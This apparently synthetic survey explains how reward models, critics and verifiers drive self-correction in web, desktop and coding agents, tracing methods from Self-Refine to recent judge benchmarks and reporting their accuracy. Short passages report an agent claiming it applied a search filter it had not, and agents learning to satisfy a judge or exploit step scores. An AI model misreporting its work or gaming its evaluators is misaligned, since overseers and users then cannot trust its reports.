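# Reward models and critics that guide self-correction in language and multimodal agents

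## What a correction loop is

In a correction loop, an AI system produces an answer or action, a judge evaluates it, and the system uses the evaluation to revise it. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text and, with suitable tools, commands, clicks or robot movements. The judge may be a separately trained model, a program such as a suite of software tests, or the same language model under a different prompt. Commercial products already contain such loops. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers hooks for running checks when a task is completed, and how OpenAI's Codex reviews its own work and iterates. They argue that such designs rest largely on engineers' rules of thumb, with little systematic evidence about which designs help.

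### An agent opens the wrong order

An agent is a model that pursues a task through a series of actions and receives the result of each. Suppose a user asks a web agent what their latest cancelled order cost. The shop is part of *WebArena* (2023), a test environment of self-contained websites that run on open-source software and hold data from real sites. Researchers can repeat experiments on these sites because they don't change as a live shop would. The agent reads the account page as text, roughly as shown in *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025). The page has a table of recent orders with number, date, total and status, and a "View Order" link in each row. The first row is the order the user asked about, #000000170, dated 17 May 2023, with the status cancelled and a total of $365.42.

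There is also a cancelled order, #000000177, for $2,126.32. Both orders appear in the agent traces in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026). Order #000000177 has the higher number but is older, dating from October 2022. An agent that assumes the newest order has the highest number will click the wrong link and, unless something corrects it, report a cost nearly six times the true one.

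The loop has four parts. The agent proposes something, here the click on #000000177 or the answer $2,126.32. A judge evaluates the proposal, perhaps by comparing dates across the table. The agent then receives feedback, usually as text in its prompt, such as a note that this order is from October 2022 and that there is a cancelled one from May 2023. Finally, the agent revises by opening #000000170, or continues if the judge found no fault. Any of these parts can fail. For example, the judge can approve the wrong order or object to the right one, and the agent can receive an accurate objection and still answer $2,126.32.

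Besides picking the wrong row, an agent can fail by repeating work it has already done. In a trace from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an agent with a longer task adds a laundry detergent to the user's wish list, finds order #000000170, reads the correct amount of $365.42, and then sets out to add a detergent again. A judge that checked only the order number would have approved that step.

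### The judge and its varieties

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's observations and actions on one task. "Judge" is the general term for anything that evaluates all or part of a trajectory. A reward model is a judge trained to give a numerical score to an answer, an action or a trajectory. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the simplest case as r = R(p, τ), where p is the problem, τ the whole attempt and r the score. This is an outcome reward model, which would reflect the click on the wrong order only as a low score at the end. A process reward model scores each step given the steps before it, so its score should drop at that click.

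A critic describes in words what is wrong and often how to fix it. A verifier, which may be a model or an ordinary program, decides whether an answer or action is correct. An oracle is a judge that knows the true answer, here $365.42. Researchers use oracles in experiments to find the upper limit of what correction could achieve. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes such set-ups as unrealistic, since anyone who already had the answer would not need an agent to find it. Even an oracle that returns only "right" or "wrong" gives an agent more information than it can normally get in deployment.

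The terms "verifier," "evaluator" and "reward model" overlap in the literature. *E-valuator* (2025) applies "verifier" to models that score each action numerically. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, treats "verifier" and "evaluator" as other names for a reward model, and uses that term broadly enough to include untrained rules and compilers. Classifying a judge by its output (a number, a verdict or a paragraph) is safer than relying on its label.

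### Where feedback comes from, and when

Feedback can come from the agent's own model, from another model, or from the environment or a tool. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes only between self-feedback and external feedback. For agents, the type of external source also matters, because a second language model may make the same mistake as the agent, such as confusing an order number with a date, while a web page simply displays the date.

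Intrinsic self-correction is revision by a model that has no evidence beyond its own earlier output. Whether a correction is intrinsic depends on the evidence, not on who writes the critique. A model that reopens an order list before criticising its own answer has outside evidence, even though no second model took part. Web agents receive such evidence constantly, since almost every click loads a new page, which is a reason for some caution in applying findings about question-answering to them.

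*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38 studies by whether the check happens before execution, at runtime or afterwards. The same three categories apply to correction in general.

A judge that checks an action before it runs has to predict what the action would do. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) does this partly with a world model, which predicts the next page a click would produce. If the predicted results of all the candidate actions look bad, the agent generates new candidates, so it doesn't have to choose the least bad of the old ones. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes clean failures, in which the action has no effect and the agent learns of it and can retry, from silent failures, in which the action takes effect but does something other than intended. Checking early is attractive because a refused click is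 a clean failure.

During the task, the judge can look at what has actually happened. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) gives a critic read-only access to a copy of the environment. The critic checks the work so far against the live state of the application and writes a critique in plain prose. The agent then carries out the corrected step and continues the original task. Knowing when to intervene is difficult because the agent may correct itself. An agent that has opened #000000177, for example, may notice the 2022 date and turn back. *When to Intervene?* (2026) calls this self-recovery and distinguishes the onset of the error (the click), its recognition (such as a remark about the date) and the recovery. Intervening too early pre-empts a recovery that would have needed no extra help, while waiting too long lets the agent waste steps after the error.

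After the attempt, the judge has the whole trajectory and the final answer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two designs for this stage of a coding task. A completion gate reopens the work and has the agent check it again. In independent review, a separate critic starts from a fresh context and returns findings before anyone accepts the result. Their scheme also covers instructions at the start and reminders during the task, but it has no layer that inspects a single action before it runs. This is perhaps natural for agents that edit files in a disposable sandbox, but would be less so for an agent that can cancel orders.

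Source and moment vary independently. For the wrong order, the combinations look like this:

| | The agent's own model | Another model | Environment or tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the click | rereads the table and compares the dates | a critic objects to the planned link | a program sorts the rows by date and refuses the click |
| During the task | remarks on the 2022 date and goes back | a critic inspects the shop and sends a note | the order page displays "October 2022" |
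| After the answer | reviews its reply of $2,126.32 | a reward model gives the trajectory a low score | a script compares the reply with the shop's records |

Without special prompting, coding agents seem to leave most of their checks until they have a complete solution. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents attempted some verification of a complete solution 99.53% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues, using different models and a different set-up, found that only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited files were followed by a recognisable checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is wide enough to make timing worth studying separately from willingness to check.

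### Revision, selection and training

The same judge can serve purposes that have little to do with revision. Liu and colleagues list reward models used to pick the best of several answers, steer a step-by-step search, refine failed steps, filter synthetic training data, and guide reinforcement learning, which changes a model's parameters so that its outputs score higher. Readers therefore can't learn much about correction from reports of a "better judge" until they know which of these uses the experimenters tested.

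Best-of-N selection samples N candidates independently and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose the web agent runs five times from the same starting page. If one run opens #000000170 and the judge scores it highest, the user gets the right figure, though no run used another's mistake to improve. If all five runs mistake the highest order number for the newest order, the judge has no correct run to choose. Kamoi and colleagues exclude this method from their definition of self-correction because it refines nothing and presupposes that the model already produces correct answers with reasonable probability. Selection also needs N fresh starts, which *WebArena* can supply but a real shop cannot once the first attempt has changed something.

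Revision makes the next attempt depend on the last one. If x is the task, yₜ the current version and fₜ the feedback on it, the model M produces

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, yₜ, fₜ).

The feedback alters the prompt, so revision can in principle reach an answer that the agent would almost never have given without it. Training instead uses the judge's scores or critiques to change the model's parameters. This can improve answers on later tasks, but it doesn't help the user who is waiting for the cost of an order.

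These uses require different things from a judge. Selection only requires ranking candidates, so a number is enough. Reinforcement learning also needs a number, because the algorithm has to optimise it. In revision, an agent given only a score of 0.2 can see that something is wrong but has to guess what, which is why Pan and colleagues regard scalar feedback as often too uninformative for correction and natural language as richer.

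Some recent judges produce both a critique and a score. The one in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) reads a trajectory and writes out its reasoning, a critique of specific flaws and an overall score. The critique can guide a revision, and the score can be used in reinforcement learning. *ToolRM* (2025), which concerns agents that call software tools, prompts a reward model to act as a critic and to output just "[correct]" if the response needs no change. Without that option, a critic would have to find fault with every response and would eventually lead an agent to change a correct one.

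### History, 2022 to 2024

The loop took its present shape over about two years, mostly in work on single answers, before web agents were widely studied. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) split the task between a generator, which writes a first draft, and a separately trained corrector, which improves it and can run several times. No data existed showing how to improve drafts, so they sampled many outputs for each problem, measured the value v of each, and paired a worse output y with a better one y′. They trained the corrector on these pairs, drawn with probability proportional to exp(α·(v(y′) − v(y)) + β·s(y, y′)), where s measures similarity and α and β set the weights. This favoured large improvements and small edits, which encouraged the corrector to revise the draft rather than replace it. They then added the corrector's own outputs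 to the pool. The corrector could also take explicit feedback, such as a sentence or a compiler's trace.

A month later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave the critic written principles. A model answered a prompt designed to elicit a harmful response, criticised its answer against one of these principles, and rewrote it. It repeated the critique and rewrite with principles drawn at random, and the final revisions became training data for a new model. Next, an AI compared pairs of responses, and its preferences were used to train a preference model (a reward model in the terms above) for reinforcement learning. The paper added a stated standard for the critique and the idea of using the loop to produce training data.

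Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) removed the training. Their method, *Self-Refine*, needs one language model and three prompts, each with a few worked examples:

1. The model receives the task x and writes a first version y₀.
2. The same model receives x and the current version yₜ and writes feedback fₜ. The examples teach it to be "actionable", naming a change that would help, and "specific", pointing to the phrase or line at fault.
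3. If the feedback meets a stopping condition, the procedure ends. The condition is a fixed number of rounds or a signal inside the feedback, such as a score.
4. Otherwise the model writes yₜ₊₁ from the task and the whole history y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ, and returns to step 2.

In one example from Madaan and colleagues, the draft is a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that this is brute force and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the next version uses the formula. Keeping earlier versions and feedback in the prompt is meant to stop the model from repeating mistakes. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. The basic procedure returns the last version, even if an earlier one was better. For tasks such as inventing acronyms, where one quality can improve while another declines, the feedback includes numerical scores that are used to choose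 among the versions.

*Self-Refine* does not fetch new evidence. Applied to the cancelled order, it would have the model reread $2,126.32 and the page text it already had. *CRITIC*, by Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), added tools to the checking step. The model sends a query to a search engine or a program to a code interpreter, and includes the result in the critique it writes in reply to the prompt "What's the problem with the above answer?" If the model judges the answer correct, the loop stops. Otherwise, the model corrects the answer and checks it again, up to a set number of rounds. Three years later, the critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* receives almost the same prompt, with "trajectory" in place of "answer". Reflexion, also from 2023, extended the idea across attempts by having the model write reflections on one try and use them in the next.

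The first surveys then tried to organise the field. Pan and colleagues compared the language model to a patient, the critic model to a doctor and the refine model to a treatment. They classified methods by what they correct, the source and format of the feedback, its timing, and how it changes the output or the model. Kamoi and colleagues were more sceptical. They required that a test of self-correction start from the best first answer the system could have given with the information available to the corrector. If the corrector uses a search engine that could also have helped with the first answer, an improvement shows that search is useful but not necessarily that correction is. The same objection applies to the cancelled order. A critic told to "go by the date, not the order number" may well correct the agent's mistake, but the agent could have been given that rule from the start.

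Much of this work rests on the hypothesis, which Kamoi and colleagues trace to 2022, that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. This seems right for the shop order, since comparing two dates is simpler than navigating the shop's menus. But an agent that recognises an error may still fail to fix it. When their own checks correctly exposed a faulty solution, the agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* repaired it in 49.36% of cases on average, and the weakest agent did so in 23.65%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) open *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by asking why a model would make an error that it can recognise and correct. That question is a problem for the hypothesis when the model receives no new evidence between its first and second answers.

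## How judges are built and how accurate they are

Most judges of agents start out as general language models or vision-language models, which also take images as input. Some developers only prompt the model for a verdict. Others train it further on labelled attempts, and the kind of label determines what the judge's output means.

### Scalar reward models

To train a scalar reward model, developers adjust its parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its score fits the label. Liu and colleagues describe a loss for each common kind of label. If the labels are "succeeded" and "failed", the model outputs a probability of success, r, and the loss is −log r for a success and −log(1 − r) for a failure. If people rated the attempts, the loss is the squared difference between the human rating and the model's score.

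Often the labels only record which of two attempts is better. The Bradley–Terry loss turns such comparisons into scores:

L = −log σ(R(p, τ⁺) − R(p, τ⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the task, τ⁺ the preferred attempt and τ⁻ the rejected one. The function σ converts the difference between their scores into a probability that τ⁺ is better. Suppose the model gives 1.2 to a run that opened the right cancelled order, #000000170, and 0.4 to a run that opened #000000177. The difference is 0.8, so the probability is 0.69 and the loss 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would push the preferred run's score up and the other's down more than twice as strongly.

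Adding 10 to both scores would leave this loss unchanged, because only the difference matters. That is enough for best-of-N selection, which only compares attempts. Correction is harder because the system must decide whether to revise at all, and a score of 1.2 alone does not show whether the attempt is right. Developers have to find a threshold using other labelled data, or train the reward model on success and failure labels from the start.

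### Labels for single steps

An outcome reward model needs one label per trajectory. A process reward model needs one per step, and so it needs a definition of a good step. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for judges of computer-using agents, the Youtu-Agent Team call an action correct if it makes success more likely:

P(success | state after the action) > P(success | state before it).

By this standard, opening #000000177 is a bad step even if the agent later turns back, and turning back is a good step. Both failed and successful trajectories can therefore contain a mix of good and bad steps.

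Human annotators have to estimate these probabilities by eye, which is slow. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent roughly 800 hours on 1,019 trajectories, about 47 minutes each, and labelled whole runs rather than steps. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the annotator with random rollouts. A model writes several completions from each step of a solution to a maths problem, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. The step's "soft" label is the share of completions that end correctly, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does.

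The choice between soft and hard labels matters when an agent can recover from a mistake. Suppose an agent gets the right cost in six of eight rollouts from the order list, but in only two of eight from the page of order #000000177, where it sometimes notices the date. The soft label drops from 0.75 to 0.25, while the hard label stays at 1 and doesn't reflect the mistake. Both labels also depend on which agent does the rollouts. A strong agent would nearly always recover, so the click would look almost harmless.

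Rollouts also take a lot of computation for agents. Running eight from each step of a 50-step trajectory means 400 further runs, each of which must start from exactly the right state of the application. To generate training examples of recovery, *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restores such states by replaying the earlier actions on a saved snapshot, with automatic updates and notifications switched off. For reasoning problems, Liu and colleagues mention OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it finds the first error by binary search. A 32-step solution then takes about five sets of rollouts.

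Step scores may not always be worth this trouble. According to Liu and colleagues, process reward models often do better than outcome reward models at selecting or searching among multi-step solutions, if the step labels are reliable. In reinforcement learning the advantage is less clear, and outcome scores sometimes work better, because step scores are noisier and easier to exploit.

### Judges that reason before scoring

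A discriminative reward model outputs only a number, while a generative judge writes an analysis followed by a verdict or score, which a program reads off the text. Developers can train a generative judge like any other language model, by making it predict the next word of example judgements. Liu and colleagues conclude that generative judges typically outperform discriminative ones built on the same base model, at least for selecting answers, but generative judges take longer to run.

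The OS-Shepherd models by Sun and colleagues take the task, the last few screenshots, and the agent's written reasoning and actions at every step, and give a reasoned verdict of success or failure. To get training data without annotators, the researchers had several strong models judge each trajectory and kept only those with nearly unanimous verdicts, which left about 100,000 examples. This filter removes the mistakes of individual judges but not those they all share, and the researchers found that judges tend to err on the same trajectories. They added a second training stage to reduce the most common shared mistake, accepting a failed run as a success.

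Long trajectories also make judging harder. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge given the one screenshot that settled the verdict became less accurate when other screenshots from the same trajectory were added. Adding meaningless images of the same total length did not cause the same drop, so plausible evidence seems to distract the judge. The paper's own judge therefore condenses the trajectory into a text timeline, then picks one screenshot at a time and asks a specific question about it, for up to eight rounds.

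Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, published in October, score steps with an untrained model and a series of prompts. Web-Shepherd, an earlier judge for web agents, compares steps with a checklist. Shang and colleagues derive the subgoals from what the agent actually did:

1. The model divides the finished trajectory into groups of consecutive steps that pursue the same subgoal.
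2. For each step it decides whether the action worked as intended and whether it helped the subgoal. A fixed table turns the two labels into a score between 0 and 1.
3. It scores each group in the same way for its contribution to the task, and revises these scores once it has seen all the groups.
4. The step's reward is r = a × (0.1 + 0.9g), where a is the step's own score and g the score of its group.

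A well-executed, useful click has a = 0.8. If its group was only exploratory, with g = 0.4, its reward is 0.8 × 0.46, or about 0.37, so a competent step towards the wrong subgoal gets a low reward.

### Critics, and the faults they invent

A critic's output is harder to grade than a number. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic of computer code trained at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. They were told to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier than ranking critiques of ordinary code because they knew of at least one real fault. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it.

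CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid for code review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so much more often than people. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could move along this trade-off by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

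reward-model score + k × number of passages criticised,

where a larger k favours longer critiques. They did not know which balance was best.

CriticGPT's critiques went to human reviewers, who often deleted some of the comments. Critiques written by a person and CriticGPT together contained fewer invented problems than those from CriticGPT alone. An agent that revises automatically has no person to filter the critiques, so it can introduce an error while trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

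### Training a critic on what happens next

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL, a method that judges a critique only by whether it leads to a correct revision. The critic comments on a first solution to a programming problem, and a second model, which stays fixed, uses the critique to write a revised program. The reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average reward over problems, first solutions and critiques.

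Training starts with imitation. The base model writes critiques with hints from actually running the code, and the critic learns to produce similar critiques without the hints. Reinforcement learning follows. The critic writes a group of critiques of the same solution, the fixed model makes one revision from each, and the tests decide. Each critique gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (R(yᵢ) − μ)/s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of R in the group. If one critique in four leads to a correct program, its advantage is +1.73 and that of the others −0.58, so the critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the successful one. If all four revisions pass or all four fail, the group teaches it nothing.

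On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the code-writing model solved 7.88% of them on its first attempt. The table shows the results after one critique and one revision. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Feedback | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
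| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique by the untrained model, based on test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

Imitation made the critic much better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 61.2 to 68.6. The revisions were no better overall, though, because the critic's feedback led the code-writing model to abandon more than a third of its correct solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the F1 score only slightly, to 69.1, but added 3.4 points to the share of problems solved, an improvement that a test of the critic's verdicts alone would have almost entirely missed.

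The last two rows compare raw test results with a written critique that interprets the same results, and the critique helped more. Some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than the written format. Still, Xie and colleagues argue plausibly that an error trace is too low-level to show how a program should change. A written critique can also give the agent a specific claim to check against the page, which a score cannot. A score is still useful in a loop because it can show whether the revision is better than the draft, so the system can keep the better one.

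CTRL's gains were uneven outside its training setting. With GPT-4o writing the code, the critic raised the CodeContests score from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, it reached 33.39%, lower than the 35.36% with an untrained critic. Training the critic also requires automatic tests, which most web tasks lack, unlike coding.

### Accuracy on whole trajectories

Researchers measure the accuracy of a judge of agents by comparing its verdicts with human labels of the same trajectories. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,302 trajectories of web agents built on four language models. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, had side effects or got stuck repeating actions. None of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and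 recognised 83.1% of the real successes. An evaluator that Jiayi Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024 had a precision of 67.7%.

The hand-written rules that web benchmarks normally use erred in the opposite direction, recognising only 55.9% of the successes, with a precision of 83.8%. One rule rejected a full sentence that named Acadia National Park because it accepted only the name. On *WebArena*, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% according to the experts, 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge and 25.6% according to the rules. Much of the literature on correction measures success with such rules, so part of a reported gain may come from answers that fit the rules better.

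Newer judges are more accurate. In July 2026, Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges of agent runs on the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of the runs correctly. On a subset of 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which the annotators had disagreed at first, it scored 69.7%, while the average judge scored 52%. Calling every run in this subset a failure would also score 69.7%, but it would miss all the successful runs, and Claude recognised about 70% of them.

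Sun and colleagues found that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. In a correction loop, a wrong acceptance stops the agent when its work still needs revision. Judges make this error partly because they rely on the agent's written record. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while changing which recent screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. Lù and colleagues had earlier described a case in which an agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had, and the judge repeated the claim. The record also contains useful information, though when Sun and colleagues removed only the stated reasoning and kept the actions, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points.

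Collecting more verdicts only partly corrects judges' errors. Running the same judge again, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. A majority vote of the three best judges beat the best single judge by about a point. At least one judge was right on 99% of the trajectories, but nobody knows in advance which one. Claude's verdicts cost about $100 for the whole set, or ten cents each. That is tolerable for checking one user's task at the end, though checking every step would multiply the cost. It is too much for the millions of verdicts that reinforcement learning needs.

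### Accuracy on single steps

Steps are harder to judge than whole runs. The annotators of *CUARewardBench* labelled 346 key steps from desktop tasks, 182 good and 164 bad. They looked for good actions that were not obvious and bad ones that seemed reasonable. In 2025 the best of seven open models judged about 68% of these steps correctly, and 80% to 82% of whole trajectories. Shang and colleagues give newer results for the steps:

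| Judge | Good steps accepted | Bad steps caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sees the run up to the step | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5, sees the whole run | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, sees the run up to the step | 95.1% | 36.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, sees the whole run | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with adaptive groups | 88.5% | 73.2% | 81.2% |

In the prompt for the whole run, judges are also asked to find the first error and any redundant steps, which makes them stricter. The same model can thus be too lenient or too severe depending on the prompt. The best result also relies on hindsight, because Shang and colleagues score a step after the trajectory has ended, using the later steps. This suits training, but a judge that interrupts an agent mid-task has only the run so far. With only that information, GPT-5 missed 38% of the bad key steps.

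On ordinary steps, most of which are fine, false alarms become the larger problem. Wan and colleagues labelled every executed step in runs of 278 tasks, 5,634 steps in all, of which only about 9% were errors. When the adaptive-group method called a key step in *CUARewardBench* bad, it was right 85% of the time. On the steps of Wan and colleagues it was right 31% of the time. Most of the drop follows from the rarity of errors. If a judge catches 73.2% of bad steps and wrongly flags 11.5% of good ones, and 9% of steps are bad, then the share of its flags that are right is

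(0.09 × 0.732) / (0.09 × 0.732 + 0.91 × 0.115) ≈ 0.39.

The best step-level judge that Wan and colleagues tested found 43.0% of the errors, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. A loop that revised every flagged step would therefore change correct steps about as often as wrong ones.

Letting a judge abstain can make its verdicts more reliable. In *CUARewardBench*, three combinations of model and prompt vote, and only a unanimous vote counts. For whole trajectories, 89.8% of "success" verdicts and 93.3% of "failure" verdicts were correct, but unanimous votes identified only 56.8% of the successful trajectories. They also caught only 24.4% of the bad steps. This may be a good tradeoff when filtering training data, where more samples are easy to get, but it leaves an agent in the middle of a task without help most of the time.

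Two other benchmarks record more than right or wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has the judge decide which subgoals each step targets, whether those subgoals are feasible at that point, and whether the step makes progress on them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators also noted whether the task was achievable and whether the agent took an efficient route.

### What judges get wrong

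Shang and colleagues examined 65 steps on which their critic disagreed with the human labels. These are presumably all of its errors, since an accuracy of 81.2% on 346 steps implies 65 errors.

| Cause | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient knowledge of the application | 27 | 41.5% |
| Visual or interaction misread | 15 | 23.1% |
| Missed constraint in the instruction | 12 | 18.5% |
| Overestimated contribution of a group of steps | 11 | 16.9% |

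In the largest category, the critic lacked knowledge of the right menu, setting or syntax. For example, it identified Chrome's password manager as the place to change cookie settings. Such a critic misses the agent's mistake and may also mark the correct route as wrong when another agent takes it. More careful reasoning is unlikely to help, and if the critic and the agent are the same model, both probably lack the same knowledge. Consulting documentation or inspecting the application would supply the missing information.

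One misread closely resembles the mistake about the cancelled order. The task was to open the latest email in a folder of bills, which listed an invoice dated 3/1/2024 above a receipt dated 12/1/2024. The critic mistook the invoice for the newer email and gave the click on it a full score of 1.0. In the missed-constraint errors, the critic did not enforce a requirement in the instruction, such as a time range or "on sale". The overestimates occurred when a group of steps achieved something irrelevant to the task, such as resizing a single layer instead of the whole image.

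The earlier *CUARewardBench* analyzes 53 errors by an older model that judged whole trajectories. It attributes only 15.1% to missing knowledge and 35.8% to faulty reasoning, such as abandoning a correct conclusion. Newer models may reason better, so missing knowledge may cause a larger share of their errors, but the two studies used different categories and tasks. *CUARewardBench* also includes a case that no judge could have verified, in which an agent correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB but the file size never appeared on the screen.

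### From a fixed test set to a live agent

All these benchmarks use recorded trajectories, so the judge's verdict has no effect on what the agent does next. In a correction loop, the verdict does affect the agent, which soon reaches states that the test set may not contain. Bu and colleagues compared about 1,500 trajectories from 12 agents with three datasets used to train such agents. The datasets contained mostly simple mistakes that are visible immediately. The agents' own errors more often involved planning or mistaken beliefs about their progress, and some could be recognised only several steps later. A judge trained or tested on the simple mistakes may do worse on the agents' own errors. Liu and colleagues report that reward models often lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the attempts changes. A corrected run almost always differs in format because it contains the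 judge's objections and the agent's responses to them.

The judge also influences which mistakes remain in the final result, because the loop stops at the first failed attempt it accepts. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11.1% of the failed runs in the full set of Sun and colleagues. If an agent failed five times in a row and each failure independently had that chance of acceptance, the judge would accept one of them with a probability of 44%. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that repeats the same failure may be rejected each time, while one that learns what satisfies the judge may be accepted sooner, which is the start of over-optimisation.

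A judge that agrees perfectly with the final measure of success is not always the most useful for training. Wan and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning with different judges, then measured success on new tasks with the benchmark's own rules. Agents trained with those rules as the judge did best on the training tasks. On the new tasks, agents trained with a model-based judge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often than those trained with the rules, a difference of about 2.9 times the standard error.

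The same gap between accuracy and usefulness appears when a critic interrupts a running agent. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares agents with and without a critic that predicts failure and intervenes. Some agents handled the interruption well, while others abandoned correct reasoning. Even with perfect predictions of which runs would fail, intervention would have raised the success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points.

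## When a model reviews its own answer without outside evidence

The simplest critic is the agent's own model, prompted to review what it has just written. Several papers from 2023 reported that this substantially improved reasoning. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same test sets and found that the improvement disappeared when the model wasn't told whether its first answer was right.

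### The 2023 experiment

Huang and colleagues had the model answer, criticise its answer and then answer again, as in *Self-Refine*. One prompt for the criticism was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The first answer served as the baseline. The model could repeat the criticism and revision once, so two rounds took five calls to the model, compared with one for the baseline. The tests used school maths word problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts and which the models had to answer from memory.

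The loop had two versions. In the oracle version, it stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the known correct answer. In the intrinsic version, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | With oracle | Intrinsic, one round | Intrinsic, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
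| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The oracle version cannot lower the score, because the model never gets to revise a correct answer. It also tells the model when an answer is wrong, since only wrong answers lead to another round. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so the model can then rule one out. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options, twice at most, it would have corrected half of its errors and reached 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that appeared to show successful reflection.

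GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by half after a single round of intrinsic self-correction. The other losses were smaller, and some were measured on few questions. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, so its drop from 95.5% to 89.0% means 13 fewer correct answers.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. It changed its answer far more often on CommonSenseQA, probably because the wrong options tend to be somewhat relevant to the question, and a model checking for problems can easily switch to one of them.

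A prompt to "find problems" implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings on two other models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. Their default prompt now began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect", but GPT-4-Turbo still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% on GSM8K after one round. With "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", it lost only half a point on each test after two rounds, or one question in 200. Review therefore didn't help the strongest model with the best prompt, but the loss was too small to be good evidence of harm. Llama 2 got much worse with every wording, falling from 62.0% on GSM8K to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds.

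### Flaws in the earlier evidence

Huang and colleagues found that RCI and Reflexion, two of the best-known methods with reported success, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this help, RCI had gained about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. Readers could easily miss this because some papers mentioned using the correct answers only in passing.

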